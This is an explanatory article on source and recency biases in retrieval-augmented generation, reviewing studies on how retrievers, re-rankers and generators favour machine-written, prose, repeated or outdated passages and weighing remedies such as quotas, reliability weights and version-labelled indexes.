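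To test whether the labels were responsible, the researchers took three retrievers trained without them and trained each further on MS MARCO, the collection of search queries. Contriever, one of the three, went from +0.280 to +0.012 on MS MARCO's own questions. The final value is close to neutral, so the evidence is the size of the shift. On 12 of the 14 datasets, the retrained model ended up on the machine-written side of zero. But on three datasets where Contriever had already favoured machine-written text, the training weakened that preference. The same training also made Contriever much better at search, raising its nDCG@5 on MS MARCO from 0.504 to 0.676.

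The paper's explanation starts from the contrastive loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score that minimises this loss is the logarithm of a ratio: how common a passage is among relevant examples, divided by how common it is among irrelevant ones. If m is the passage's meaning and a is its style, the ratio splits into two terms:

$$s(q,d) = \log \frac{p_{\text{rel}}(m \mid q)}{p_{\text{irr}}(m \mid q)} + \log \frac{p_{\text{rel}}(a \mid q, m)}{p_{\text{irr}}(a \mid q, m)} + C(q)$$

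The last term depends only on the question, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second term is zero only if relevant and irrelevant passages with the same meaning have the same mix of styles. Suppose 60% of the relevant examples and 40% of the irrelevant ones are polished prose. Polish then adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to a passage's score, and a lack of polish subtracts the same amount, whatever the passage is about.

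In practice, people tend to mark edited, well-written passages as relevant, while the rest of a collection is more mixed. This difference can be seen in perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 11 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 11 equally likely next tokens. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages had lower perplexity than the others. Machine-written passages also had lower perplexity than human-written ones, averaging 11.1 compared with 15.0. A retriever that learns to score predictable text higher will therefore score machine-written text higher, even if its training data contained none.

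Perplexity itself accounts for very little of a retriever's score, with a correlation between −0.02 and −0.03 across 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages. There is stronger support in the embeddings, where the average step from a human passage to its machine-written version points in a similar direction to the step from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one. Length doesn't explain the preference. The machine-written versions were usually shorter, but when the researchers made them longer than the originals, the five label-trained retrievers still favoured them on most datasets, though less strongly.

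In a company, this preference could place a machine-written summary of a policy above the policy itself. It may also lower the scanned memo's ranking, since misspelled words are hard to predict.

### When one collection is much larger than the others

A source can dominate the results without any such preference. For *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026) created 1,782 questions from French parliamentary debates of 1887 and coverage of those debates in two newspapers, *Le Gaulois* and *L'Intransigeant*. Debate passages made up 80.6% of the top three results, 83.6% of the top five and 86.8% of the top ten. The researchers call this a strong corpus bias.

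The collection's make-up suggests that, if anything, the retriever slightly favoured the newspapers. The collection has 963 debate documents and 157 newspaper ones, so debates account for 86% of it, or 95% if the count includes agendas, vote lists and similar material. Picking documents at random would have put at least as many debates in the top three as the retriever did.

The imbalance appears when the results are compared with the evidence that the questions needed. A language model wrote each question from known passages, so the right sources are on record. The debates supplied all the evidence for 897 questions, half of it for 571 that paired a debate with a newspaper, and none for 314 that compared the two newspapers. That averages 66% over all the questions and 32% over those that needed two sources. By either figure, 80.6% is too much. (Other passages might also answer some questions,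 so these shares are approximate.)

Pellet and colleagues also tested a re-ranker. The table shows recall as a percentage.

| Evidence needed | Recall@3, search only | Recall@3, re-ranked | Recall@10, search only | Recall@10, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One debate passage | 67.8 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| A debate and a newspaper | 47.8 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| Two newspapers | 14.3 | 10.4 | 29.3 | 48.4 |

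For the questions that needed newspapers, the re-ranker moved many of the right passages into the top ten but pushed some out of the top three. It would therefore help a generator that receives ten passages but hurt one that receives three. The researchers suggest that the re-ranker's training didn't match this material. Searching only the newspapers greatly improved the results for questions that compared them, so the retriever could find the right passages when passages from the debates weren't taking up places in the results.

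Size differences can be even larger in commercial data. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) built the test set *HETERQA* from business listings on the review site Yelp. Its index has 7.89 million text entries (mostly reviews and tips), 0.20 million photos and 0.15 million table records. Text makes up 96% of the entries, so the researchers searched each kind of source separately and merged the lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which counts a photo in first place as much as a review in first place.

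Even with separate searches, the best system found only 33% of the correct businesses in its top ten. Re-ranking helped more or less depending on which sources a question needed. It raised the recall@10 of keyword search by 14.8 points on questions that combined table data with reviews and photos, but by only 3.1 points on those that combined table data with locations and a graph of customers' opinions. Su and colleagues didn't measure each source's share of the results, so their tests can't show whether one source crowded out another.

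### Prose, tables and damaged markup

The generator can also give sources unequal weight after they reach the context. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, tested whether the format of a piece of evidence affects which side a language model takes. They paired 4,000 factual claims with three counterclaims each, which made 12,000 contradictions, and put the evidence for the two sides in different formats:

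- ordinary prose
- a table
- an infobox, the list of labelled facts found beside many Wikipedia articles
- a knowledge graph, here a list of three-part statements such as "(Grave of the Fireflies, has_director, Isao Takahata)"

For each of the ten models, the researchers removed any claim the model could produce from memory in even one of 16 attempts. They also randomised the order of the evidence.

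When conflicting evidence came in different formats, the models presented both sides in only 3% to 24% of cases. They did so more often when both sides were in prose. When they took one side, they tended to favour prose and knowledge graphs over tables and infoboxes. Larger models in the same family were no more balanced than smaller ones.

That ranking depends partly on how much information each version contains. Models favoured structured evidence more as it grew from 4 entries to 8 and then 12, both over a shorter version in the same format and over prose. A further test compared prose and structured versions that stated the same facts. The figures below are the structured version's share of the one-sided answers, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

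| Format compared with prose | Share of one-sided answers |
|---|---|
| Table | 0.398 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.336 |
| Infobox | 0.235 |

Prose still won, but tables now did better than knowledge graphs.

Liu and colleagues also damaged the markup of the structured versions by replacing brackets, colons and separators with blanks or other characters, but left the facts intact. The models' preference for those versions over prose fell sharply. When a clean version and a damaged one had the same format, the models favoured the clean one, and heavy damage had little more effect than moderate damage.

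In these results, whether a structured source wins depends on its length and condition. A long, clean table can beat a short one, while a damaged table with the same facts can lose to a paragraph. Discounting a damaged table may be sensible, because a parser that garbled the separators may have garbled the figures too, though this is only weak evidence of a mistake. Favouring a table for its number of entries is harder to defend, because eleven facts about something else don't make the twelfth more likely to be true. If the 2026 memo gave its retention period in a table and the handbook page gave its own in a sentence, the handbook would have an advantage unrelated to which rule applies.

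### Source labels and repeated text

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the publisher's name in the same way. They used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, so the models couldn't know which fact was right. Both facts appeared as tables, to remove differences in style, and each pair appeared in both orders. The models chose between answers A and B, first without source names and then with them. The measure is the change in the probability of A:

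$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

For example, a model might give answer A a probability of 0.50 when no sources are named, and 0.62 when A is attributed to a government agency and answer B to a social media account. The preference for the agency is then 12 percentage points.

All 13 models, which ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, favoured facts with a named source over facts without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

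This order looks reasonable as a starting point, since a government registry is usually a better source for a person's date of birth than an anonymous account. Because the sources were invented and had no track record, the models were relying on general associations from training, which could be wrong for a particular subject. In a company, for example, an official page may be years out of date while a chat message from the legal team gives the current exception.

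In one test, the models didn't have to guess, because a third option correctly stated that the question couldn't be answered. Without source names, eight of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10%. Asking a model which source is more credible is a poor way to check which one it favours in practice. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model clearly named one source as more credible but favoured the other when it had to settle a conflict.

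Repetition easily reversed these preferences. Schuster and colleagues compared one government table with social media evidence presented in three different ways, and measured how far the preference shifted from a baseline of one table on each side.

| Social media evidence | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
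| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when given two tables, even when both came from the same account, but they kept to the government answer when given one table that named both accounts.

The models responded strongly to a copied message and only slightly to a second name, which is close to the reverse of what the evidence supports. In the earlier example, a memo had odds of 6 to 1 over a single chat message. A second, independent message with the same record would reduce those odds to 4 to 1 (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 against 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), while a copy of the first message should leave them at 6 to 1.

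The finding is another reason to remove duplicates. Ross and colleagues found that five copies of a document barely reduced accuracy, but their documents agreed. When documents conflict, copies can change the answer. A context with the handbook page, its copy in a staff guide and one memo contains "24 months" twice and "12 months" once.

These tests used short forced-choice answers and models released before 2026, so newer generators may behave differently. A team can run the same check on its own generator by adding a copy of one passage to the context and comparing the answers.

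### Which sites AI search engines cite

AI search engines cite the web pages they use, so anyone can count which sites they cite most. Schuster and colleagues point to Dai and others (2025), who found that political bias in the choice of sources strongly influenced which news articles language models cited. They also cite Khan and others (2026), who found consistent preferences for particular sources in news, academic and shopping tasks.

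Citation counts can show that a few sites dominate, but not whether those sites deserve to. If an encyclopaedia receives 15% of an engine's citations, that is too much if it supplies 5% of the useful evidence and too little if it supplies 25%. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial engine's index, so they can't easily tell whether the engine favours a site or just indexes many of its pages. They can still collect a sample of questions, have people find the best available sources for each, and compare those sources with the ones the engine cites.

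### Reserving space for each source

The most direct remedy is a quota, which gives each source a fixed part of the context. Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026), in *W-RAG*, applied an adjustable version to long business documents such as policies and merger reports. Their system searches four collections of about 500 documents each: corporate, scientific, regulatory, and market news. It ranks passages within each collection, so passages from different collections never compete directly. Each collection j then gets a score:

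$$S_j = 0.7\,S_{\text{topic}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{size}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{category}}$$

The topic score measures how well the collection's topics match the request. The size score rises with the number of documents and reaches its maximum of 1 at 200. The category score is 0.2 if the collection matches at least one topic, even loosely, and 0 otherwise. A collection's part of the token budget T is its share of the total score:

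$$T_j = \frac{S_j}{\sum_k S_k}\,T$$

Across 16 combinations of subject and document type, the system met 109% more of the requirements for each document than a standard pipeline with one combined ranking. It met 58% more than a pipeline that also used topic information but still ranked everything together, which is the fairer comparison. For merger reports, the standard pipeline met an average of 35% of the requirements, the pipeline with topic information met 44%, and the system met 71%.

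The mix of sources in the context also affected the mix in the generated text. When the researchers changed the quotas by hand, giving a different collection only 5% of the context each time, the sources used in the finished text changed accordingly. If a pipeline gives one source too much of the context, the answer is therefore likely to have the same imbalance.

The test favoured quotas, because the researchers designed the documents to need evidence from several collections. Dhulipala and colleagues didn't test requests for which one source was clearly best, but the split can be calculated from their formula. A collection that matches every topic exactly gets the highest possible score, 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84. If the other three match only the general category, each scores 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.35, and the best collection gets only 44% of the context. If they match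 nothing, each still scores 0.1 for its size, and together they get 26%.

Of the 897 questions that needed one passage from the French debates, 67.8% had the right passage among the top three results and 54.8% had it in first place. A rule that gave one of the three places to the debates and one to each newspaper would therefore reduce recall on these questions to roughly 55%. The same rule would help with the 314 questions that compared the newspapers, since it would guarantee a passage from each.

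A fixed quota thus moves errors from one type of question to another. It may be better to choose sources according to the question, as Pellet and colleagues also suggest. A classifier could send questions about the press to the newspapers and leave other questions unrestricted. The classifier would also make mistakes, so it might be safer to reserve one place for each plausible source and fill the rest by relevance.

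### Weighting sources by reliability

Another remedy is to multiply each passage's similarity score by a weight for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on 120 health documents:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

The researchers set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government documents down to 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for machine-written text. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the share of deliberately misleading documents, which all carried low weights, only fell from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. Ten questions are too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers also note that someone could avoid the penalty by labelling a misleading document as trustworthy.

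Multiplying similarity by source weight can exclude the best evidence when it comes from a low-weighted source. Suppose the chat thread about open complaints has a similarity of 0.80 and a weight of 0.40, for a score of 0.32. An official page with a weight of 0.90 needs a similarity of only 0.36 to score higher. Many pages that mention recordings but don't cover retention could reach that similarity, and the exception would then drop out of the context.

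Weights that differ less would reduce this risk, but they also improved the results less. On four of the questions, 50% of the top five documents were relevant when ranked by similarity alone. This rose to 55% with weights that differed by at most 0.25, and to 80% with weights that differed by 0.65.

A team could limit the damage from weighting sources by reliability if it used reliability only when passages conflict. The re-ranker would choose passages by relevance alone, and the generator would receive each passage's source type and an instruction to follow the more reliable source when passages disagree. A chat thread that adds a condition to a memo without contradicting it would then stay in the context. The team would also need to check the reliability weights against a sample of past answers from each source, since a source type that is reliable for legal rules may be unreliable for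 technical settings.

### Changing the retriever or the generator

Changes to training can reduce a preference at its source. The study of machine-written text compared three ways of choosing the irrelevant examples used in training. The standard method mixes passages that are relevant to other questions with hard negatives from a search. If only the passages relevant to other questions are used, all the examples, relevant or not, come from the same pool of well-written passages, so style no longer helps to tell them apart.

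This change moved the average Δ from −0.097 to −0.023. Part of that improvement comes from averaging, because preferences in opposite directions on different datasets cancel out. The average size of the preference, ignoring direction, roughly halved, from 0.099 to 0.050. Average nDCG@5 fell from 0.493 to 0.475, and on one set of web search questions it fell from 0.706 to 0.640. Some of that loss may be unrelated to style, since training on hard negatives also helps a retriever make finer distinctions.

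A team can also correct an existing retriever without training it again. The researchers averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human-written versions of 1,100 passages, which gives a direction n of length 1. They then removed that direction from every passage's embedding v:

$$v' = v - \langle v, n \rangle\, n$$

The correction left between 13% and 68% of the original preference, depending on the retriever. It can also overshoot. On a set of scientific claims, it moved one retriever from a slight preference for machine-written text (−0.025) to a larger preference for human text (+0.095). If the best source in a collection is fluent, or is machine-written and carefully checked, either correction removes an advantage that was helping users.

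Liu and colleagues tried balancing the generator's attention weights. If one piece of evidence receives a total weight of 0.30 and the other 0.10, the method scales both to 0.20. The three models they tested then presented both sides more often, but their one-sided answers still favoured the same formats. Presenting both sides is useful when the evidence is evenly matched, but it gives the weaker source too much space when the other is much better.

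Converting all the evidence to one format is simpler, and it also led models to present both sides more often. But conversion can introduce mistakes. In a check of the converted evidence that Liu and colleagues used, 98.7% was factually accurate. At that rate, converting a million passages would leave errors in about 13,000 of them.

The effect of repetition is easier to reduce through training. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer probabilities with and without a repeated table, and added an instruction to consider how credible the sources were. The effect of repeating a social media table fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. An instruction alone also helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources. The trained model also responded less to two tables from different accounts, so it may undervalue agreement between independent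 sources. Removing copies before generation avoids this problem if the pipeline can distinguish copies from independent sources that agree.

None of these remedies would reliably settle the question about call recordings. Removing the staff guide's copy would stop "24 months" from appearing twice, and reserving a place for chat threads would keep the exception from being dropped. But the handbook page and the memo are both official documents from the same company, so they would get the same reliability weight. To choose between their figures, the pipeline needs a record of which document replaced the other.

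## Out-of-date snapshots and superseded documents

A superseded document was correct when somebody wrote it but no longer applies. In the call-recordings example, the handbook page with the 24-month rule became one in September 2026, when the memo cut the period to 12 months. An assistant could still answer "24 months" for any of three reasons:

- The memo isn't in the index.
- The index contains both documents, but the handbook page ranks higher and the memo drops out before generation.
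- The generator receives the handbook page, with or without the memo, and uses the old figure.

Each fault needs a different fix. A better re-ranker can't supply a missing memo, and copying the documents more often won't help if the generator already has both figures and uses the wrong one.

### When the new document is missing from the index

The simplest cause of an out-of-date index is delay. If a program copies the company's documents on the first of each month, it takes about 15 days on average for a new memo to reach the index. Many systems check for changes every few minutes instead, but an update can fail for a single file, for example when the parser crashes on a bad scan. The rest of the index is still current, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for the gap. Comparing the list of stored files with the list of indexed ones each night would find it. A team can also add a test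 document containing a made-up fact and measure how long it takes to appear in search results.

Changing an existing page is harder than adding a new one, because the index stores the page as several chunks. Suppose an editor shortens the handbook page from six chunks to four. A program that overwrites chunks 1 to 4 leaves the old chunks 5 and 6 in the index, although the page no longer contains that text. If the program instead deletes all six chunks first and then fails to write the new ones, the page disappears from the index. It is safer to write the new chunks under a new version number, switch searches to that version, and only then delete the old chunks.

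Removing a passage from an HNSW index also breaks the search graph's links that run through it, so many vector databases only mark the passage as deleted and leave it out of the results. After many deletions and additions, searches may fail to reach some newer passages even though the index contains them. Rebuilding the graph makes these passages reachable again.

Changing the embedding model can also hide documents. Two models generally give the same text unrelated vectors, so a question's vector can only be compared with passage vectors from the same model or its matching passage encoder. Suppose a team embeds new documents with a new model but keeps the old model for questions and older documents. Two unrelated unit vectors in 768 dimensions usually have an inner product between −0.1 and 0.1, while the handbook page might score 0.7, so dense search would almost never return the memo even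 though it is in the index. If the two models produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions, the database will normally reject the new ones, which makes the problem visible.

To change embedding models safely, a team embeds every chunk again with the new model to build a second index, then switches the index and the question encoder at the same moment. Any document that arrives during the rebuild has to go into both indexes, or it will disappear from searches after the switch.

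### When the old document ranks higher

In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether re-rankers put current facts above outdated ones. From Wikidata, a database that records when each fact began and ended, they took facts that had changed since 2020, such as a footballer's club or a team's head coach. They matched these to old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. The test has 7,316 questions about current facts. Half ask explicitly for the latest information, and half only imply it by using the present tense.

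Each question comes with 51 passages. One is from the current version of the article and contains the answer. The other 50 are the wrong passages that an embedding model scored highest. Some are sections of the current version that don't answer the question, and the rest are outdated passages from older versions or from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The question and every passage are dated, so a re-ranker has the information it needs to tell which passages are outdated.

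The researchers tested 19 re-rankers. Each question had one right passage, and their main measure was 100 divided by that passage's rank, averaged over the questions. Scores on the explicit questions ranged from 24 to 66. The best re-ranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, fell from 66 to 59 when the questions only implied a need for current information. GPT-4o put the right passage in the top five for 99% of the explicit questions, but it scored 50, the same as if it had always ranked that passage second. A generator given GPT-4o's top five passages would therefore nearly always get the current fact, but often below an outdated one.

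Of the wrong passages that ranked above the right one, 84% to 98% were obsolete, depending on the re-ranker and the type of question. An and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards older passages with rich content. But the paper doesn't report what share of all the wrong passages was obsolete, and those percentages mean little without it. If 45 of the 50 passages were obsolete, about 90% of the wrong passages that a random ordering placed above the right one would be obsolete too.

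Most of the wrong passages were probably obsolete. The current but unhelpful passages all came from one version of one article, while the obsolete ones could come from several versions and the 2018 copy. The weakest re-rankers' mistakes also suggest this. About 90% of those mistakes were obsolete passages, and they should be a rough sample of all the wrong passages because these re-rankers ranked many wrong passages above the right one.

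Comparisons between re-rankers are more informative, because all 19 ordered the same passages. On the questions that only implied a need for current information, 98% of the wrong passages that Qwen3-Reranker-8B ranked above the right one were obsolete. The figure was 86% for gte-multilingual-reranker-base, a smaller model from Alibaba with a slightly higher overall score (62 compared with 59). Some re-rankers therefore seem more prone than others to ranking obsolete passages highly. The test clearly shows that re-rankers often fail to put the current passage first, but it doesn't show that they generally rank obsolete passages above other wrong ones.

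### When a recent date raises the rank

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), seems to have found the opposite. It tested whether an invented publication date changes how a language model ranks a passage. Seven models each re-ranked 100 search results for each of 129 questions. The researchers then added dates to the passages, from 1926 for first place to 2025 for last place, and had the model rank them again. The new top ten passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than the old top ten, depending on the model and the set of questions, and one passage moved 95 places.

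Part of that shift would appear even without a preference for recent dates. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any passage that replaced one of them was newer. Fang and colleagues don't report a control run with the same date on every passage, which would have shown how much the order changes when the dates don't differ.

A second test used pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. After a model chose one, the researchers dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked the model again. The four models switched to the passage dated 2025 in 9% to 25% of pairs. Some of these switches may also be noise, since adding any text can change a close decision, but the result fits a moderate preference for recent dates.

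Both findings can be true, because a preference for recent dates can decide a close comparison but be too weak to outweigh differences in the text. Suppose a recent date adds 0.05 to a passage's score. The newer of two equally relevant passages then ranks higher, but an older passage still ranks above a newer one if it scores 0.15 more for its text, because it is more detailed or repeats the question's words. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain why the findings differ, since both studies included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

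The invented dates were unrelated to whether a passage was still valid, while the real dates in *FRESCO* helped to identify the current fact. Re-rankers may therefore slightly favour passages with recent dates, whether or not the fact has changed.

### Adding a passage's age to its score

A common remedy is to mix relevance with a recency score that falls as a document ages. In this version, the recency score halves every 12 months:

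$$\text{score}(d) = 0.7\,\text{rel}(d) + 0.3 \times 2^{-a/12}$$

Here rel(d) is the relevance score, from 0 to 1, and a is the document's age in months. The table applies the formula to invented relevance scores as of December 2026.

| Document | Relevance | Age in months | Recency score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo (12 months) | 0.70 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| New page on a related subject | 0.60 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
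| Handbook page (24 months) | 0.90 | 36 | 0.125 | 0.67 |

The memo now ranks above the handbook page, as it should. But so does the new page, which doesn't answer the question. The new page would also rank above any other 36-month-old document with a relevance of 0.90, including one whose rule is still in force.

In this example, the memo ranks above both the handbook page and the new page only when recency has a weight of at least 22% but under 27%. Another question would have a different range, and sometimes no weight would work. Weighting recency could also push the chat thread about open complaints too far down the ranking, even though the thread's exception still applies. If the thread were two years old, recency would add only 0.075 to its score, compared with 0.25 for the memo.

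Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off with an earlier benchmark, *HoH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and turned changed facts into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their search engine kept both old and new versions of articles. Penalizing older documents cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but the share with a document containing the current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%.

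An ordinary re-ranker didn't separate current passages from outdated ones either. With one embedding model, it raised the share of questions with a current passage in the top five from 73% to 78%, and the share with an outdated one from 55% to 57%.

An and colleagues compared several remedies by applying each to Qwen3-Reranker-8B. They tested changing facts with their own questions and stable facts with ordinary Google questions. The scores are mean average precision out of 100, which also rises when relevant passages are ranked higher.

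| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original re-ranker | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM, which adds a date score | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG, which multiplies by a date score | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Further training, one passage at a time | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Instruction tuned for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Instruction tuned for both | 77.7 | 61.0 |

TempRALM gained 15 points on changing facts and lost 21 on stable ones. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers gave the passages for stable facts random dates, while dates in a real collection are usually somewhat informative.

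The last three rows suggest that most of the trade-off is avoidable. To tune the instructions, a language model looked at examples of ranking errors, explained what was wrong with the current instruction and rewrote it. It also merged instructions that worked well on different kinds of question. After ten rounds, the best instruction for questions about changing facts was to look for the latest information as of the question's date and filter out anything outdated. A team can use such an instruction without retraining the re-ranker, but the re-ranker has to be based on a capable model. With one based on the small Llama 3.2 3B, the same method raised the score on changing facts only from 15.5 to 22.3.

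### When the generator uses the outdated passage

Ouyang and colleagues also tested generators that received both the current and the outdated passage. The prompt included today's date and each passage's date, with an instruction to prioritize the newest information. The table shows results for a context of one current passage and two irrelevant ones, before and after an outdated passage was added. Figures are percentages of answers, and in the remaining cases the model said it didn't know.

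| Generator | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with it | Wrong, without outdated passage | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 80.8 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 68.5 | 4.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 | 19.9 |

Irrelevant passages did far less harm. Increasing their number from two to six lowered the largest model's share of correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

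The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between generators. Ouyang and colleagues scored each generator as its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. When Llama 3.1 70B received only the current and the outdated passage, it scored 84 with the newest first and 61 with the newest last. Qwen2.5-7B scored 8 with the newest first and 62 with the newest last. Sorting passages by date can therefore help one generator and badly hurt another, so a team has to test the order on the model it uses.

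In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave the generator only an outdated document, although it could already answer correctly without it. They collected 317 "reversals", cases in which official advice or rules had changed, from medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and online platform policies (70). One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

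The researchers first asked each question without any document and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then added a one-sentence document giving its year and the old recommendation, and counted how many answers became wrong. With neutral wording, 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to medical questions became wrong (16 of 53), as did 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's (19 of 51). In the other three fields, the rates were about 15–17% for Llama and 29–44% for Qwen.

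The rates for medical questions rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the documentation if it conflicted with their training. Many RAG prompts contain a similar instruction because it discourages fabrication, but it also removes a useful check on out-of-date documents.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in 2026, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without a document, depending on the field. An outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). The rates were much lower in the other fields, which had fewer questions, at 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't specify which prompt wording this test used. If it was the instruction to follow the documentation, that instruction partly explains the overturned answers. The medical rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary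 pipeline would fail.

Ignoring all documents wouldn't be a good solution. When the researchers supplied a current document instead, six models corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they hadn't got right on their own, and no correct answer became wrong. For a company's private rules, the generator also has no figure from its training, such as "12 months", to compare with the handbook page.

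### A document's date and the end of its validity

Ahmed and colleagues then tested what information a model needs to recognise that a document no longer applies. They took 50 reversals for which an official source stated when the old rule ended. The model received the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date before the rule ended and once with a date after it, and chose between the old and the new answer. The measure is the change in how often it chose the old one:

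$$G = P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{still valid}) - P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{superseded})$$

A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the dates would score 0. The researchers gave the model either the dates alone or a statement, written as a sentence or a small table, of when the old rule stopped applying.

| Generator | Dates alone | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
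|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Dates alone helped little, while a stated end of validity almost completely solved the problem for the two large models. The weak result for dates is partly because a 2021 rule can still apply in 2025, so the two dates don't show whether it has changed. That information has to come from the model's training or from another document.

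The stated end also made this test easier than real use. With only two possible answers, a model told that the old one has expired can choose the other. In a live system, a model without the new document would have to answer that the current rule is unknown.

The researchers also looked inside the two large models, using up to 20 cases per model in which the model had responded correctly to the change of date. When they copied the internal state for the evaluation date from one version of the prompt to the other, the model's preference moved to the answer that matched the copied date. Copying the state for the document's own date had almost no effect. The parts of the network involved also helped compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare values once they have an end date.

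Labelling a document as outdated doesn't always stop a model from relying on it, at least if the model is small. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each medical document was current, it called all 87 outdated documents superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate prompt that told it to follow the documentation, it still abandoned 35 of its 53 correct answers when given the outdated documents.

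The wording of a correction can matter as well. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied systems that save a model's processed form of a text to avoid reprocessing it for each question. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a correction placed beside the old text changed the answer to about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. With 512 revisions in the prompt, the share fell below a tenth. A correction that named the question it answered worked more than nine times out of ten, but a false one worked almost as often. A memo that reads "The retention period for call recordings is now 12 months" may therefore work better than one that reads "New period: 12 months", whether or not the period is correct.

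### Confusing editions of the same document

Two editions of a document can both be correct. A 2023 financial statement remains the right source for 2023 figures after the 2024 statement comes out. The pipeline then has to match the edition to the question instead of always choosing the newest one.

The AI company Seekr tested this with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, as Sugue (2026) reports in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*. With only the right statement in the context, Llama 3.3 70B answered 95.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B 92.5%. Adding similar statements from other years reduced this to 85.0% and 87.5%, or eight and four fewer correct answers. When the system had to search all the statements, accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 37.1% and 30.4%, mostly because it retrieved the wrong statement.

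Embeddings separate editions poorly because a year or version number is a small part of the text. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a programming library. Version 2.1 added a "bias" setting to one component. For a question about this setting in version 2.0, the search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages described the setting and the 2.0 page didn't mention it. The right answer was that version 2.0 had no such setting.

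Their system works as follows:

1. During indexing, it groups the versions of each document, puts them in order and labels every chunk with its document and version.
2. It compares consecutive versions and stores a description of each change as a separate entry. It also stores changes listed in release notes.
3. A language model identifies which document and version a question is about, and whether the question asks for content, a list of versions or a change.
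4. For a content question, the system searches only chunks from the right version. For a question about a change, it looks up the stored changes.

Stuhlmann and colleagues tested indexes organised by version on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about amended UK laws. These indexes raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points over ordinary retrieval. Most of that gain doesn't require a complicated database, since a plain filter on document and version labels reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for their graph of versions without the stored changes.

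The stored changes helped most when no document stated the answer. One such question was when a certain feature was added to a program. Every version after a certain point described the feature, but none identified it as new, so finding the answer required comparing two versions. Storing the changes raised accuracy on such questions by a further 21 to 36 points. Similarly, if somebody had simply replaced "24" with "12" on the handbook page, no document would state when the rule changed, but comparing the two versions would show it.

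### Recording which rule applies when

Sorting by date is no substitute for a record of versions. Stuhlmann and colleagues note that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that the documentation for the older version 3.6.15 is newer than the documentation for 3.8.10. Similarly, *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) notes that a legal or regulatory document can replace one published after it if the two take effect on different dates. It therefore excludes replaced documents instead of adjusting their scores.

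For company rules, the date a rule takes effect can matter more than the date on the document. Suppose the September memo says the 12-month period starts on 1 January 2027. In December 2026, the handbook's 24-month period would still be correct, and any method that favoured the newest document would give the wrong answer.

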